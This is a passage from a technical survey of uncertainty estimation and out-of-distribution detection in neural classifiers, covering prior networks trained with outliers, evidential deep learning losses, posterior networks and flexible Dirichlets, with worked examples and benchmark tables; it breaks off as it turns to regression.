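The theorem does not cover the precision, which rises only if the largest logit itself keeps rising. If we subtract t from every logit in the example, the logits become −0.5t, −t and −1.5t. The class probabilities do not change, but at t = 10 the precision is 0.007, far below the flat distribution's 3 and low enough to correctly flag this input as unfamiliar.

Far enough from the training data, as the predicted probability of one class approaches 1, mutual information and differential entropy are both low enough that the input looks familiar, whatever the Dirichlet's precision. Mutual information falls to zero because it can never exceed total entropy, which also falls to zero. Differential entropy falls without limit because a Dirichlet whose mean is close to a corner of the simplex has nearly all its probability mass there.

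Each pixel value in a photograph lies between 0 and 1, so photographs cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem does not apply to them directly. To test how much this limit helps, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until an ordinary classifier was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They also moved the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values, and the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. Training the network to be uncertain on noise raised the median factor for CIFAR-10 to 45.3 but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

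Other architectures extrapolate differently. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with the distance from a training example:

zₖ(x) = Σᵢ wₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Far from every example, all the terms approach zero, and so do the logits. Hein and colleagues proved that the class probabilities then become nearly equal. If the same logits set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, those parameters all approach one, which is the flat target, even if there were no outliers in training. Hein and colleagues called achieving the same guarantee in a neural network an important open problem.

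### Where to put the outliers

Nobody can sample from the true distribution of future unfamiliar inputs. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) notes that the standard solution is to substitute a different real dataset. The alternative is to generate outliers, but then the designer has to decide how far from the familiar data to put them.

In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) argued for placing training outliers close to the in-distribution data. They trained a small softmax classifier on two clusters of points, along with 100 outliers for which the target was equal probability for both classes. When the outliers were scattered over a square from −50 to 50 on each axis, the classifier remained overconfident just outside the clusters. When the same number of outliers came from a smaller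 square, from −20 to 20, it was confident only on the clusters. Lee and colleagues suggested that the effect of outliers near the clusters' boundary might spread to the rest of the space.

For images, they generated such outliers with a generative adversarial network. In this setup, a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. They added a term that rewards the generator for images to which the classifier gives equal class probabilities. The discriminator keeps the generated images close to the real ones, while the added term moves them away from images the classifier classifies confidently. They trained the classifier and the generator in alternation. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, this training raised the share of LSUN scenes that a CIFAR-10 classifier rejected from 14.0% to 39.1%. For a classifier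 trained on SVHN house numbers, the share rose from 46.3% to 98.9%.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, disputed both parts of the argument. They used two clusters in a similar square and placed the training outliers close to the clusters. The classifier was still highly confident at many points farther out, as one would expect from the theorem on ReLU networks. The two toy results are compatible, because a network can stay uncertain up to the edge of one test square and become confident beyond it, or become confident sooner when the outliers are closer to the data.

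The generator also missed part of the boundary, even in two dimensions and after much tuning. Vernekar and colleagues point out that the earlier demonstration started from a classifier already trained on outliers near the boundary, so the generator had help finding regions it was supposed to find on its own.

They recommended adding a "reject" class for the outliers. The growth of the logits then becomes useful, because if the reject logit rises fastest in every outer region, the probability of the reject class increases with distance. A flat Dirichlet is harder to maintain, because every logit would have to stay at zero along every ray. In their toy test, the reject class worked with outliers near the boundary, and both methods worked when the outliers covered the whole square. They could not guarantee the result in general, and Lee and colleagues had found that a reject class did worse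 on images.

Malinin and Gales avoided the problem of coverage in their experiments with artificial data by surrounding the clusters with a thin shell of outliers. This is easy in two dimensions, where a modest number of points can form a shell without wide gaps. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and no practical set of outliers can surround the familiar images in that many dimensions. A real dataset used as outliers covers only a few of the ways an input can be unfamiliar.

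### When the outlier set is a poor match

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues, which used real images as outliers, shows the effect of a poor match. An SVHN classifier trained with CIFAR-10 outliers reached an AUROC of 100% on TinyImageNet and LSUN, neither of which it had seen in training. When they swapped the datasets and trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN outliers, its AUROC rose from 46.6% to 99.9% on SVHN but fell from 39.6% to 31.8% on TinyImageNet and from 40.7% to 34.8% on LSUN. The classifier had evidently learned to recognise house numbers, which didn't help it detect unfamiliar photographs.

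Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was an unusually weak baseline. Other papers report around 90% for ordinary networks on the same datasets, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

Training on outliers made from noise has a similar limitation. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, it raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC for detecting SVHN images from 85.0% to 97.8%, but the AUROC for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like CIFAR-10's, went from 85.6% to 85.0%.

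The clearest failure among prior networks is the one Malinin and Gales trained on CIFAR-100 in 2019, with TinyImageNet images as outliers. The table compares its AUROCs, in percent and computed from mutual information, with those of an ensemble of five ordinary networks trained without outliers.

| Network trained on CIFAR-100 | SVHN | LSUN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 78.9 | 85.6 | 76.5 |
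| Prior network, TinyImageNet outliers | 84.8 | 100.0 | 57.8 |

Averaged over the three test sets, the prior network beats the ensemble by half a point, but the average hides its result on CIFAR-10, where it was barely better than guessing and the ensemble scored almost 19 points higher. An ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier tested by Hein and colleagues also did better on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 71.8%, though it had a different architecture. The outlier training may therefore have made detection on CIFAR-10 worse.

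Malinin and Gales blamed the classifier as well as the outliers. A network that misclassifies 28% of its familiar images has learned only roughly what familiar images look like, and they expected a more accurate one to detect outliers better. The perfect score on LSUN may also have a simpler explanation. TinyImageNet and LSUN images are shrunken photographs, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of small web images. A network could separate the two groups by traces of how the files were prepared, without learning anything about their content. This is a guess, but it would account for both the 100.0% and the 57.8%.

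### Concentrations below one

A better training target can help a network learn more from the outliers in its training set, though it cannot supply missing ones. The loss that Nandy and colleagues proposed in 2020 trains the network to give outliers concentration parameters below one. This widens what they call the "representation gap", the difference between the Dirichlets for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If an ambiguous familiar image gets Dir(10,10,10), its mutual information is 0.03. An outlier has a mutual information of only 0.10 with Dir(3,3,3), but 0.84 with Dir(0.1,0.1,0.1).

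The obvious way to get such outputs is to keep the reverse-KL loss and change the outliers' target concentration parameter from 1 to 0.1 for every class. Nandy and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, and the AUROC on TinyImageNet fell from 83.8% to 80.4%. They argue that some terms in the new loss push each concentration parameter down while others push up the precision, which is the sum of those parameters. The loss is in principle still lowest at the intended target, but they report that the network often gave the same outlier some parameters above one and some below, so its output could resemble that for a familiar image.

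This is why their own loss controls the logits through a separate sigmoid term. Adding the precision itself to the loss does not work, because it grows exponentially with the logits and can make the cross-entropy negligible. It also caused numerical failures in training. The sigmoid levels off in both directions, so once the logits reach about 5 for familiar images or −5 for outliers, moving them further barely lowers the loss. A logit of 5 gives a concentration parameter of 148, and a logit of −5 gives 0.007.

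For CIFAR-100, Nandy and colleagues set the weight λ on this term to 0.5 for familiar images and −0.49 for outliers. They also trained versions with one of the weights set to zero. The table gives AUROCs in percent for detecting TinyImageNet images with a CIFAR-100 network. The first row uses the largest class probability as the score, and the other rows use mutual information.

| Weight on familiar images | Weight on outliers | AUROC |
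|---|---|---|
| 0 (outlier exposure) | 0 | 89.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 91.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 93.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.49 | 94.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from raising the concentration parameters of familiar images. The corner-heavy target for outliers adds only 0.9 points once the weight for familiar images is in place. It has a larger effect on how far the uncertainty scores of outliers lie from those of misclassified familiar images. Nandy and colleagues measured this distance as the KL divergence between Gaussians fitted to the two sets of scores. For the CIFAR-100 network, it was 44.5 with the corner-heavy target and 1.8 with a flatter one. For CIFAR-10, it was 2.1 and 1.5, so the benefit was larger for the network with more classes.

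Concentrations below one may also extrapolate better. If all the logits are negative at the outliers and keep falling beyond them, the precision shrinks with distance, as in the shifted version of the example above. Mutual information would still eventually fall to zero, so precision would be the safer score for very distant inputs. The choice hardly matters on the benchmark photographs, where both scores gave 94.5% in the last row of the table. Nothing in the loss prevents a logit from rising again beyond the outliers. The CIFAR-100 failure also remains untested with this method, because Nandy and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the outlier set for their CIFAR-100 network.

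### A comparison in which outliers did not help

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, retrained many of these networks and found no clear advantage from outlier data. Their most useful comparison is between the reverse-KL prior network and belief matching, which uses no outliers. They proved that the two losses are equivalent apart from the outlier term. The table gives AUROCs in percent, again computed from mutual information. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and the last column uses corrupted versions of the familiar images.

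| Familiar data | Method | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Prior network, with outliers | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Belief matching, no outliers | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Prior network, with outliers | 74.8 | 73.1 | 61.6 | 72.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Belief matching, no outliers | 71.5 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 64.8 |

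On CIFAR-10, the network with outliers was 13 to 25 points worse on every test set. On CIFAR-100, the results were mixed, and belief matching's scores on SVHN varied by almost ten points between runs, which is more than the difference between the methods.

The 72.6% is hard to reconcile with the 98.2% that Malinin and Gales reported in 2019 for the same kind of network, trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the outlier set. Shen and colleagues traced such discrepancies to batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales a network's internal values. During training it uses the average and spread of those values over the current batch of images, and afterward it uses stored averages. When they removed these layers from two standard architectures, the prior network detected OOD images better. They do not identify the mechanism, but familiar images and outliers may have different averages,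 in which case the stored values would suit neither group.

Despite these results, training with outliers can still help. In the experiments by Nandy and colleagues, every method that used outliers beat the ordinary network by a wide margin. The retrained prior network's training probably did not work as intended, because the network detected house numbers much less well than the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues tested, which had an AUROC of 85.0%. Still, the results show that a routine choice of architecture can remove the benefit of outliers. This is a practical weakness, because large networks often rely on batch normalization, and a designer who has no examples of the unfamiliar inputs to come may not notice the failure.

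### When detection can be learned at all

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) bears on whether any method could do better without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. It studies a learner that receives only familiar examples and must then sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. The learner knows a collection of possible pairs of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar, but not which pair it faces.

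Their results depend on what the pairs have in common. If the two distributions in a pair can produce the same input, no detector can be perfect. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that ruling out this overlap is not enough. Any finite set of familiar examples is consistent with infinitely many pairs, and an input between two examples may be familiar under one pair and OOD under another. Neither more data nor a more flexible network resolves this ambiguity.

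OOD detection becomes learnable if there is a known minimum distance τ between familiar and OOD inputs. The general procedure is to accept an input only if the training examples rule out its being OOD. With a minimum distance, this means accepting everything within τ of a training example and rejecting the rest. The detector never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, one can calculate in advance how many examples the detector needs for a given error rate. Otherwise, the detector can still reach that error rate, but no single number of examples is enough for every case.

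Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for two non-overlapping distributions when there is a known limit on how abruptly the probability density of either one can change. Assuming only that the familiar inputs form a convex region is not enough in two or more dimensions. If their distribution also has a density, the learner can succeed by accepting everything inside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the examples. Even then, there is no way to know in advance how many examples it will need.

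Even when detection is learnable in this sense, it can require too many examples to be practical. Covering a square with sides of length 10τ takes about a hundred examples spaced τ apart. Covering a cube with the same side length in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image would take about 10^3,072. Real photographs, however, occupy a tiny part of that space, and the assumption of a minimum distance is more plausible for a trained network's internal features than for raw pixels. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and popular benchmarks have such favourable properties.

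These theorems apply to learners that never see outliers, so they do not rule out success for prior networks, which are trained with an outlier set. That set gives the learner information about which OOD distributions to expect, but the learner cannot tell from in-distribution examples alone how closely the outliers resemble the OOD inputs it will meet later.

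## Training without outliers

A designer without a suitable outlier set can train on familiar data alone. No training example then has a flat target, so the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs has to come from something other than the examples. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One changes the loss so that the network starts from a flat distribution and adds evidence only where the labels support it. The other changes how the network computes its output so that the evidence must fall to zero away from the training data.

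### Evidence on top of a flat distribution

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a ReLU, whose output is never negative. They treat the output eₖ as the evidence for class k and set

αₖ = eₖ + 1

With no evidence for any class, the result is the flat Dirichlet. The idea comes from subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with incomplete knowledge, which divides one unit of belief among the classes and leaves the remainder for "I do not know":

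bₖ = eₖ / α₀ and u = K / α₀

The remainder u is often called vacuity. If a ten-class network has 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, the precision α₀ is 50, the belief in that class is 0.8 and the vacuity is 0.2. Vacuity depends only on the precision, so ranking inputs by vacuity gives the reverse of ranking them by precision.

The main part of the loss is the squared difference between the label and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet. It has an exact formula,

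Σₖ (yₖ − mₖ)² + Σₖ mₖ(1 − mₖ) / (α₀ + 1)

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first sum is the squared error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet.

Sensoy and colleagues add a KL penalty that pulls the output towards the flat distribution:

λₜ KL[Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)]

Here α̃ is the same as α, except that the parameter for the correct class is reset to 1. The penalty therefore applies only to evidence for wrong classes. The penalty's weight in epoch t is λₜ = min(1, t/10), which reaches its maximum of 1 at epoch 10.

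If the correct label in a three-class example is class one and the evidence is 8, 1 and 0, the output is Dir(9,2,1), with a mean of 0.75, 0.167 and 0.083. The squared error is 0.25² + 0.167² + 0.083² = 0.097, and the variance is 0.403 / 13 = 0.031. For the penalty, α̃ is (1,2,1), and the KL divergence of Dir(α̃) from the flat distribution is ln 3 − 5/6 = 0.265. In epoch five the penalty has half its full weight, so the loss is 0.097 + 0.031 + 0.133 = 0.261. The table gives the loss at full weight for this output and three others.

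| Output when class one is correct | Squared error | Variance | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(9,2,1), mostly right | 0.097 | 0.031 | 0.265 | 0.393 |
| Dir(9,1,1), wrong evidence removed | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.076 |
| Dir(1,1,1), no evidence | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.833 |
| Dir(1,9,2), confidently wrong | 1.431 | 0.031 | 1.769 | 3.230 |

In the first row, one misplaced unit of evidence adds more to the loss than everything else combined. In the last row, dropping all the evidence would cut the loss from 3.23 to 0.83. Sensoy and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for any example the network cannot classify.

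An untrained network misclassifies most examples, so a strong penalty at the start could push it to the flat distribution before it learns anything. Increasing λₜ gradually is meant to prevent this. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) also warns that the KL term can dominate early training. According to *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), an evidential classifier does not strictly need the term, but including it can change both the amount of evidence and the class probabilities. The term can therefore affect almost any uncertainty score computed from the output.

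Sensoy and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits and tested it on notMNIST, which contains images of letters. They trained another on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. In both cases, the network's mean predictions on unfamiliar images had entropy closer to the maximum than those of dropout, an ensemble or several Bayesian networks. Accuracy on familiar images was 99.3% for MNIST and 83% for the five CIFAR-10 classes, close to the best of the other methods.

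These results are weaker evidence than they look. Sensoy and colleagues plotted entropy only for unfamiliar images and gave no AUROC, and a network that was too uncertain about every input would also do well on such a plot. Accuracy did rise as they rejected the more uncertain predictions, so the network was not equally uncertain about all inputs. But they scored every method by the entropy of its mean prediction, to be fair to methods that have no measure of evidence, so the comparison does not show whether the amount of evidence is itself useful.

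The loss also does not control the output far from the data. In the earlier example of a ray leaving the training data, the logits at distance t were 0.5t, 0 and −0.5t. With a ReLU, the evidence is 0.5t for class one and zero for the others, so the output at t = 20 is Dir(11,1,1). Its precision is 13, compared with about 22,000 for the exponential version, but it still grows with distance.

### One label counted many times

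The squared-error loss also fails to set any particular precision for an example that is easy to classify. The loss keeps falling towards zero as evidence for the correct class grows, from 0.055 for Dir(11,1,1) to 0.0009 for Dir(101,1,1).

Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, proposed a loss that does, called belief matching. They treat the class probabilities for each image as unknown, start from a flat Dirichlet and count the label as one observation. Variational inference, a standard method for fitting a simple distribution to a Bayesian posterior, then gives the loss

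L = ψ(α₀) − ψ(αᵧ) + λ KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)]

where y is the correct class. The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet. Sensoy and colleagues had tried this average and rejected it because it produced too much evidence. In belief matching, the KL term applies to the whole output, including the correct class, which keeps the evidence finite.

With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at the exact Bayesian posterior. For three classes this is Dir(2,1,1), which gives the correct class a probability of only 50%. With a thousand classes, it would be 0.2%. Most training images are unique, so each has only one label, which is too little evidence to outweigh a flat prior.

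The solution is to make λ small. The best output then has a parameter of 1 + 1/λ for the correct class and 1 for the others, so each label counts as 1/λ observations. With λ = 0.01, the target for an example of class one is Dir(101,1,1). The loss is 0.085 at this target, 0.199 at the less certain Dir(11,1,1) and 0.113 at the more certain Dir(1001,1,1). The weight λ is thus the reciprocal of the β that sets the sharp target in a prior network, and in both methods the designer chooses the precision.

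A weaker starting distribution, with parameters well below one, would give the same mean prediction. Joo and colleagues avoided it because the derivative of the digamma function is very large near zero (more than 10,000 at 0.01), which makes training unstable. Even with a flat starting distribution, they had to begin with a low learning rate and limit the size of each update to train deep networks.

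The effect of λ also depends on the number of classes, so a value that suits ten classes can give the correct class a much lower target probability when there are a thousand. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Joo and colleagues used 0.001 for one network and 0.0001 for a larger one. With the first value, the target for a correctly labelled photograph has a mean probability of 50% for its class, and with the second it is 91%. The rest is spread evenly over the other 999 classes.

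Belief matching improved the class probabilities themselves. Joo and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, this error fell from 13.5% with softmax to 4.3%, close to the 3.5% of an ensemble of five networks. Classification error fell from 25.0% to 23.9%. Without the KL term, which softens the targets, it was 24.7%, so most of the gain in accuracy came from that term.

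Joo and colleagues also fine-tuned the last layer of an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on unfamiliar photographs. The predictions for house numbers and food had high entropy, but those for a dataset of cars did not. They point out that "automobile" is one of the CIFAR-10 classes, so the confident predictions were reasonable.

However, nothing in this loss makes the evidence decrease away from the training data. Shen and colleagues trained a network with belief matching on points from three clusters in two dimensions, and its uncertainty did not separate the region of the data from the empty space around it. Yet a CIFAR-10 network trained with the same method was very good at detecting house numbers. This may be because a network trained on photographs learns features that respond strongly to its own classes and more weakly to most unfamiliar photographs. Its evidence would then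 be lower for those photographs even though the loss doesn't require it, but nothing guarantees this for a given kind of input. On CIFAR-10, average detection improved with every reduction in λ from 0.1 to 0.0001. This fits the explanation, because a smaller λ sets a larger evidence target for familiar images, which leaves more room for unfamiliar ones to fall below it.

### Evidence from a density

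The posterior network, which a group led by Bertrand Charpentier proposed in 2020, builds the fall in evidence into the output. A neural network called the encoder turns the input x into a short list of features z. For each class, a density model then estimates how common such features are among the training examples of that class. The concentration parameters are

αₖ = 1 + N p(k) p(z | k)

where N is the number of training examples, p(k) is the fraction that belong to class k, and p(z | k) is the density of the features in that class. This follows the rule for updating a Dirichlet by adding the number of observations in each class, but replaces a count of identical inputs, which is almost always zero or one, with a smooth estimate.

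The density models are normalizing flows. A flow applies a series of reversible transformations to a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. It computes the exact density at any point by accounting for how much each transformation stretches or squeezes space. Because the density must integrate to one, raising it at the training examples lowers it elsewhere. The model therefore has to assign little evidence to most of the feature space, even though training includes no outliers.

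Suppose there are two features, three classes and 100 training examples of each class. The features of each class follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the three Gaussians are centred at (0,0), (6,0) and (0,6).

- A new input has the features (0,0), at the centre of class one. The density of class one there is 1/(2π) = 0.159, so its evidence is 100 × 0.159 = 15.9. The other two centres are six standard deviations away and contribute less than a millionth of a unit. The output is Dir(16.9, 1, 1), which gives class one a probability of 89%.
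- Another input has the features (−5,−5). Its distance from the centre of class one is about 7.1, and the density there is 0.159 × exp(−25). The evidence is about 0.0000000002, and even less for the other classes, so the output is the flat Dir(1,1,1) for all practical purposes.

Unlike a count, a density depends on the units of the features. If every feature in this example were ten times larger, the density at the centre of class one would be a hundred times smaller, and the evidence there would fall from 15.9 to 0.16. The number of features matters even more. For a class of 5,000 images, the formula gives about 20 units of evidence at the centre of a Gaussian with six features, but 0.002 with sixteen.

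Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, changed the method to deal with this and to make it cheaper. Their natural posterior network fits a single density to the features of all classes, while the posterior network needs one per class. A separate linear layer predicts the class probabilities χₖ, as in an ordinary classifier. The parameters are then

αₖ = 1 + n χₖ, where n = B p(z)

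The constant B is a "certainty budget" that the density distributes over the feature space. Charpentier and colleagues found that increasing B with the number of features helped the density cover the larger space. This increase makes the method practical, but n no longer corresponds to a number of training examples. The same design can predict measurements and counts if another distribution replaces the Dirichlet.

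"Natural Posterior Network" proves that the evidence vanishes far from the training data, whereas Hein and colleagues showed that softmax confidence grows there. Both proofs use the fact that a ReLU network's outputs grow steadily along a ray. In the natural posterior network, this growth moves the features away from the training clusters, and their density approaches zero. The theorem assumes that the density's slope is bounded and that no feature is a linear combination of the others in the linear function the network computes far along the ray. It covers almost every direction but, like the earlier theorem, does not apply directly to photographs, so an unfamiliar photograph can still have the features of a familiar one.

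### Unfamiliar photographs with familiar features

Shen and colleagues observed this problem in a posterior network they trained with only two features so they could plot the whole feature space. The density model worked as intended and gave high uncertainty everywhere outside the familiar clusters. But the encoder had placed the OOD images inside those clusters, so they got low uncertainty too.

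This is called feature collapse. An encoder trained to tell a ship from a frog may discard information that does not help with that task. If a house number differs from the training photographs only in properties the encoder discards, no density model applied to the features can detect the difference.

The table gives their AUROCs, in percent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Belief matching is included because it does not use a density.

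| Network | Score | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | Mutual information | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Posterior network | Mutual information | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Posterior network | Differential entropy | 95.5 | 90.6 | 86.8 | 97.8 |
| Natural posterior network | Mutual information | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Natural posterior network | Differential entropy | 67.0 | 60.6 | 54.6 | 69.7 |

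The posterior network did well, but slightly worse than belief matching on every test set. In the test with two-dimensional clusters, it did better than belief matching, and the density methods were clearly better at recognising regions without data. The density therefore solves a problem that these image benchmarks may hardly test. On photographs, the encoder limits how much the density can help.

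The natural posterior network did far worse. Its mutual information was usually higher for the familiar image than for the OOD one, and Shen and colleagues do not explain why. Charpentier and colleagues had reported highly competitive OOD detection with their own networks, so the retrained version may not have worked as intended. The network also needs extra training stages for its density, which create more chances for error.

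Shen and colleagues conclude that density models "may not perform well even for moderate dimensionality". This is plausible, since training examples become sparse as the number of features grows. Their posterior network used six features and their natural posterior network used sixteen, and the second did worse. But the two networks also differ in several other ways. The accompanying plot uses only two features, and there the density model was accurate and the encoder caused the problem. The evidence is therefore stronger for feature collapse than for density models failing at moderate dimensionality.

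### Training examples that produce no evidence

Evidential networks also have a problem on familiar data. Their loss can push the evidence for a difficult training example to zero, as in the worked example above, and the network may then be unable to learn from that example again. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) describes this problem and notes that the KL penalty can make it worse by moving more examples towards zero evidence. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, December 2025) analyses the problem for several versions of the network and offers a more general remedy.

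Training changes each of a network's parameters in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. If every logit is negative, a ReLU outputs zero evidence for every class, and a small change in the logits leaves the evidence at zero. The gradient is then also zero, whatever the correct label is.

Making the evidence an exponential of the logit, eₖ = exp(zₖ), weakens the effect but does not remove it. With three classes and all logits at −5, the gradient of an ordinary softmax cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit is −0.67, a strong push upwards. For an evidential network with the loss −ln(αᵧ/α₀), the gradient is only −0.0045, about 150 times weaker, because it is multiplied by the evidence, exp(−5) = 0.0067.

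Pandey and colleagues showed the problem by training a small network on just four MNIST digits. An ordinary classifier soon labelled all four correctly. An evidential network with a ReLU and the squared-error loss learned two of them, while its evidence for the other two fell to almost zero. Its accuracy was still 50% after 100 iterations, even without a KL penalty. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of network reached about 36% test accuracy, nearly 40 points below an ordinary classifier.

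Their remedy adds another term to the loss whenever the logit zᵧ for the correct class is negative:

−u zᵧ

The vacuity u weights the new term. With no evidence, u equals 1, so the gradient for the correct logit is −1 and the network can learn again. In the example with logits of −5, u is 0.993 and the new term provides almost all of the gradient. As evidence accumulates, u falls, and the term disappears once the correct logit is positive.

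The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The network for TinyImageNet was a transformer, which explains its high accuracy compared with other networks in this literature.

| How the network computes evidence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.1 | 19.5 | 55.5 | 33.1 |
| Exponential | 98.8 | 95.2 | 75.8 | 90.0 |
| Exponential with the new term | 99.0 | 95.4 | 76.0 | 90.6 |

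Most of the improvement comes from replacing the ReLU. The new term adds 0.1 to 0.6 points, and Pandey and colleagues found similarly small gains with two other smooth functions. Under ordinary settings, the term therefore adds little accuracy to a network that already uses an exponential.

The term matters much more when the KL penalty is strong. With a penalty weight of 1 on CIFAR-100, the standard evidential network's accuracy fell to 34.3%, while the corrected network's stayed at about 70%. The standard network still had the lower calibration error, 1.6% compared with 26.4%. It gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes for many images, so its low confidence matched its low accuracy. The corrected network's accuracy was much higher than its confidence.

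Removing the penalty is not a good solution, because without it the CIFAR-100 network had low vacuity on all test images, whether its predictions were right or wrong. The right weight also varies between datasets. For an evidential network with a squared-error loss, the settings in *probly* use a final KL weight of 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet. The correction makes choosing the weight less risky, because a penalty that is too strong no longer stops the network from learning.

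Sensoy and colleagues wanted the network's evidence to fall to zero for training examples it could not fit, but the new term pushes the evidence back up for every training example, including mislabelled or truly ambiguous ones. Because the term applies only to training examples, it does not directly lower the evidence for unfamiliar inputs.

Sensoy and colleagues had chosen a squared-error loss over two others. Pandey and colleagues also found that this loss gave consistently lower accuracy on MNIST than the other two. The squared-error loss can never exceed 2, which limits the size of the gradients and slows learning.

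### A distribution with several peaks

A Dirichlet whose parameters are all above one has a single peak. If a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, such a distribution can be concentrated around equal probabilities for the two, or it can be wide. It cannot represent the judgement that the digit is clearly one or the other but that the network does not know which. Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, published in October 2025, replaced it with the flexible Dirichlet, which can have a peak for each class. It is a weighted mixture of ordinary Dirichlets:

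Σₖ pₖ Dir(α + τ eₖ)

In this formula, eₖ is a list with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, so each component adds τ units of evidence to a different class. The network outputs the parameters α, the weights pₖ, which sum to one, and the number τ. The mean probability of class k is

mₖ = (αₖ + τ pₖ) / (α₀ + τ)

This is a weighted average of the ordinary Dirichlet's mean, αₖ/α₀, and the weights pₖ, which come from a softmax, so the method combines an evidential network with an ordinary classifier in proportions that depend on the input. When τ = 1 and pₖ = αₖ/α₀, the mixture equals Dir(α), so ordinary evidential networks are a special case.

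With α = (1,1,1), τ = 20 and p = (0.5, 0.5, 0), the output is half Dir(21,1,1) and half Dir(1,21,1). An ordinary Dir(11,11,1) has the same mean, about 48% for each of the first two classes. Yoon and Kim measure epistemic uncertainty as the sum of the variances of the class probabilities, which is 0.38 for the mixture and 0.02 for the ordinary Dirichlet. The mixture's variance is higher because its mass is near two corners of the triangle, while the ordinary Dirichlet has a single peak between them.

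The training loss is the squared error averaged over the new distribution, plus the squared difference between the label and the weights p. It has no KL penalty and no coefficient to tune. Yoon and Kim also use spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. This helps keep the evidence from becoming too large.

Yoon and Kim tested the flexible network on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes clean digits with deliberately ambiguous ones, and used Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing as the OOD data. Epistemic uncertainty should be lowest for clean digits, higher for ambiguous ones and highest for clothing. In an ordinary evidential network, the scores for ambiguous digits and clothing overlapped heavily, and some clean digits also had high scores. The flexible network separated the three groups in the intended order. They also report state-of-the-art results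 when some classes have few examples and when the in-distribution data are noisy.

The better separation on Dirty-MNIST may owe as much to spectral normalization, the softmax component or the absence of a KL penalty as to the ability to represent several peaks. In the example above, the two-peaked output has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.38, but the flat Dirichlet has only 0.17. If the network gave ambiguous digits two sharp peaks and clothing a flat distribution, it would wrongly assign the digits more epistemic uncertainty than the clothing. The loss also discourages such peaks. When half the labels for similar images are 4 and half are 9, two outputs with the same mean have the same squared error, so the one with the smaller variance has the lower loss. The loss is 0.36 lower for Dir(11,11,1) than for the two-peaked mixture.

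## Regression, where the prediction is itself a bell curve

In regression, a network predicts a number instead of a class, such as the distance from a camera to the object at each pixel of a photograph. A common type of regression network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², which describe a Gaussian, or bell curve, over the possible answers. The variance represents data uncertainty, such as noise in the measured distances. Like a softmax probability, it shows little about how much training data supports the prediction.

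For regression, a second-order distribution is a distribution over bell curves. The likely curves should nearly coincide on a familiar input, even if noisy data make each one wide, and should differ in centre and width on an unfamiliar input.

### Four parameters for one number

The usual choice is the normal-inverse-gamma (NIG) distribution, which does for the Gaussian what the Dirichlet does for class probabilities. The network outputs four parameters, γ, ν, α and β, which define two random draws:

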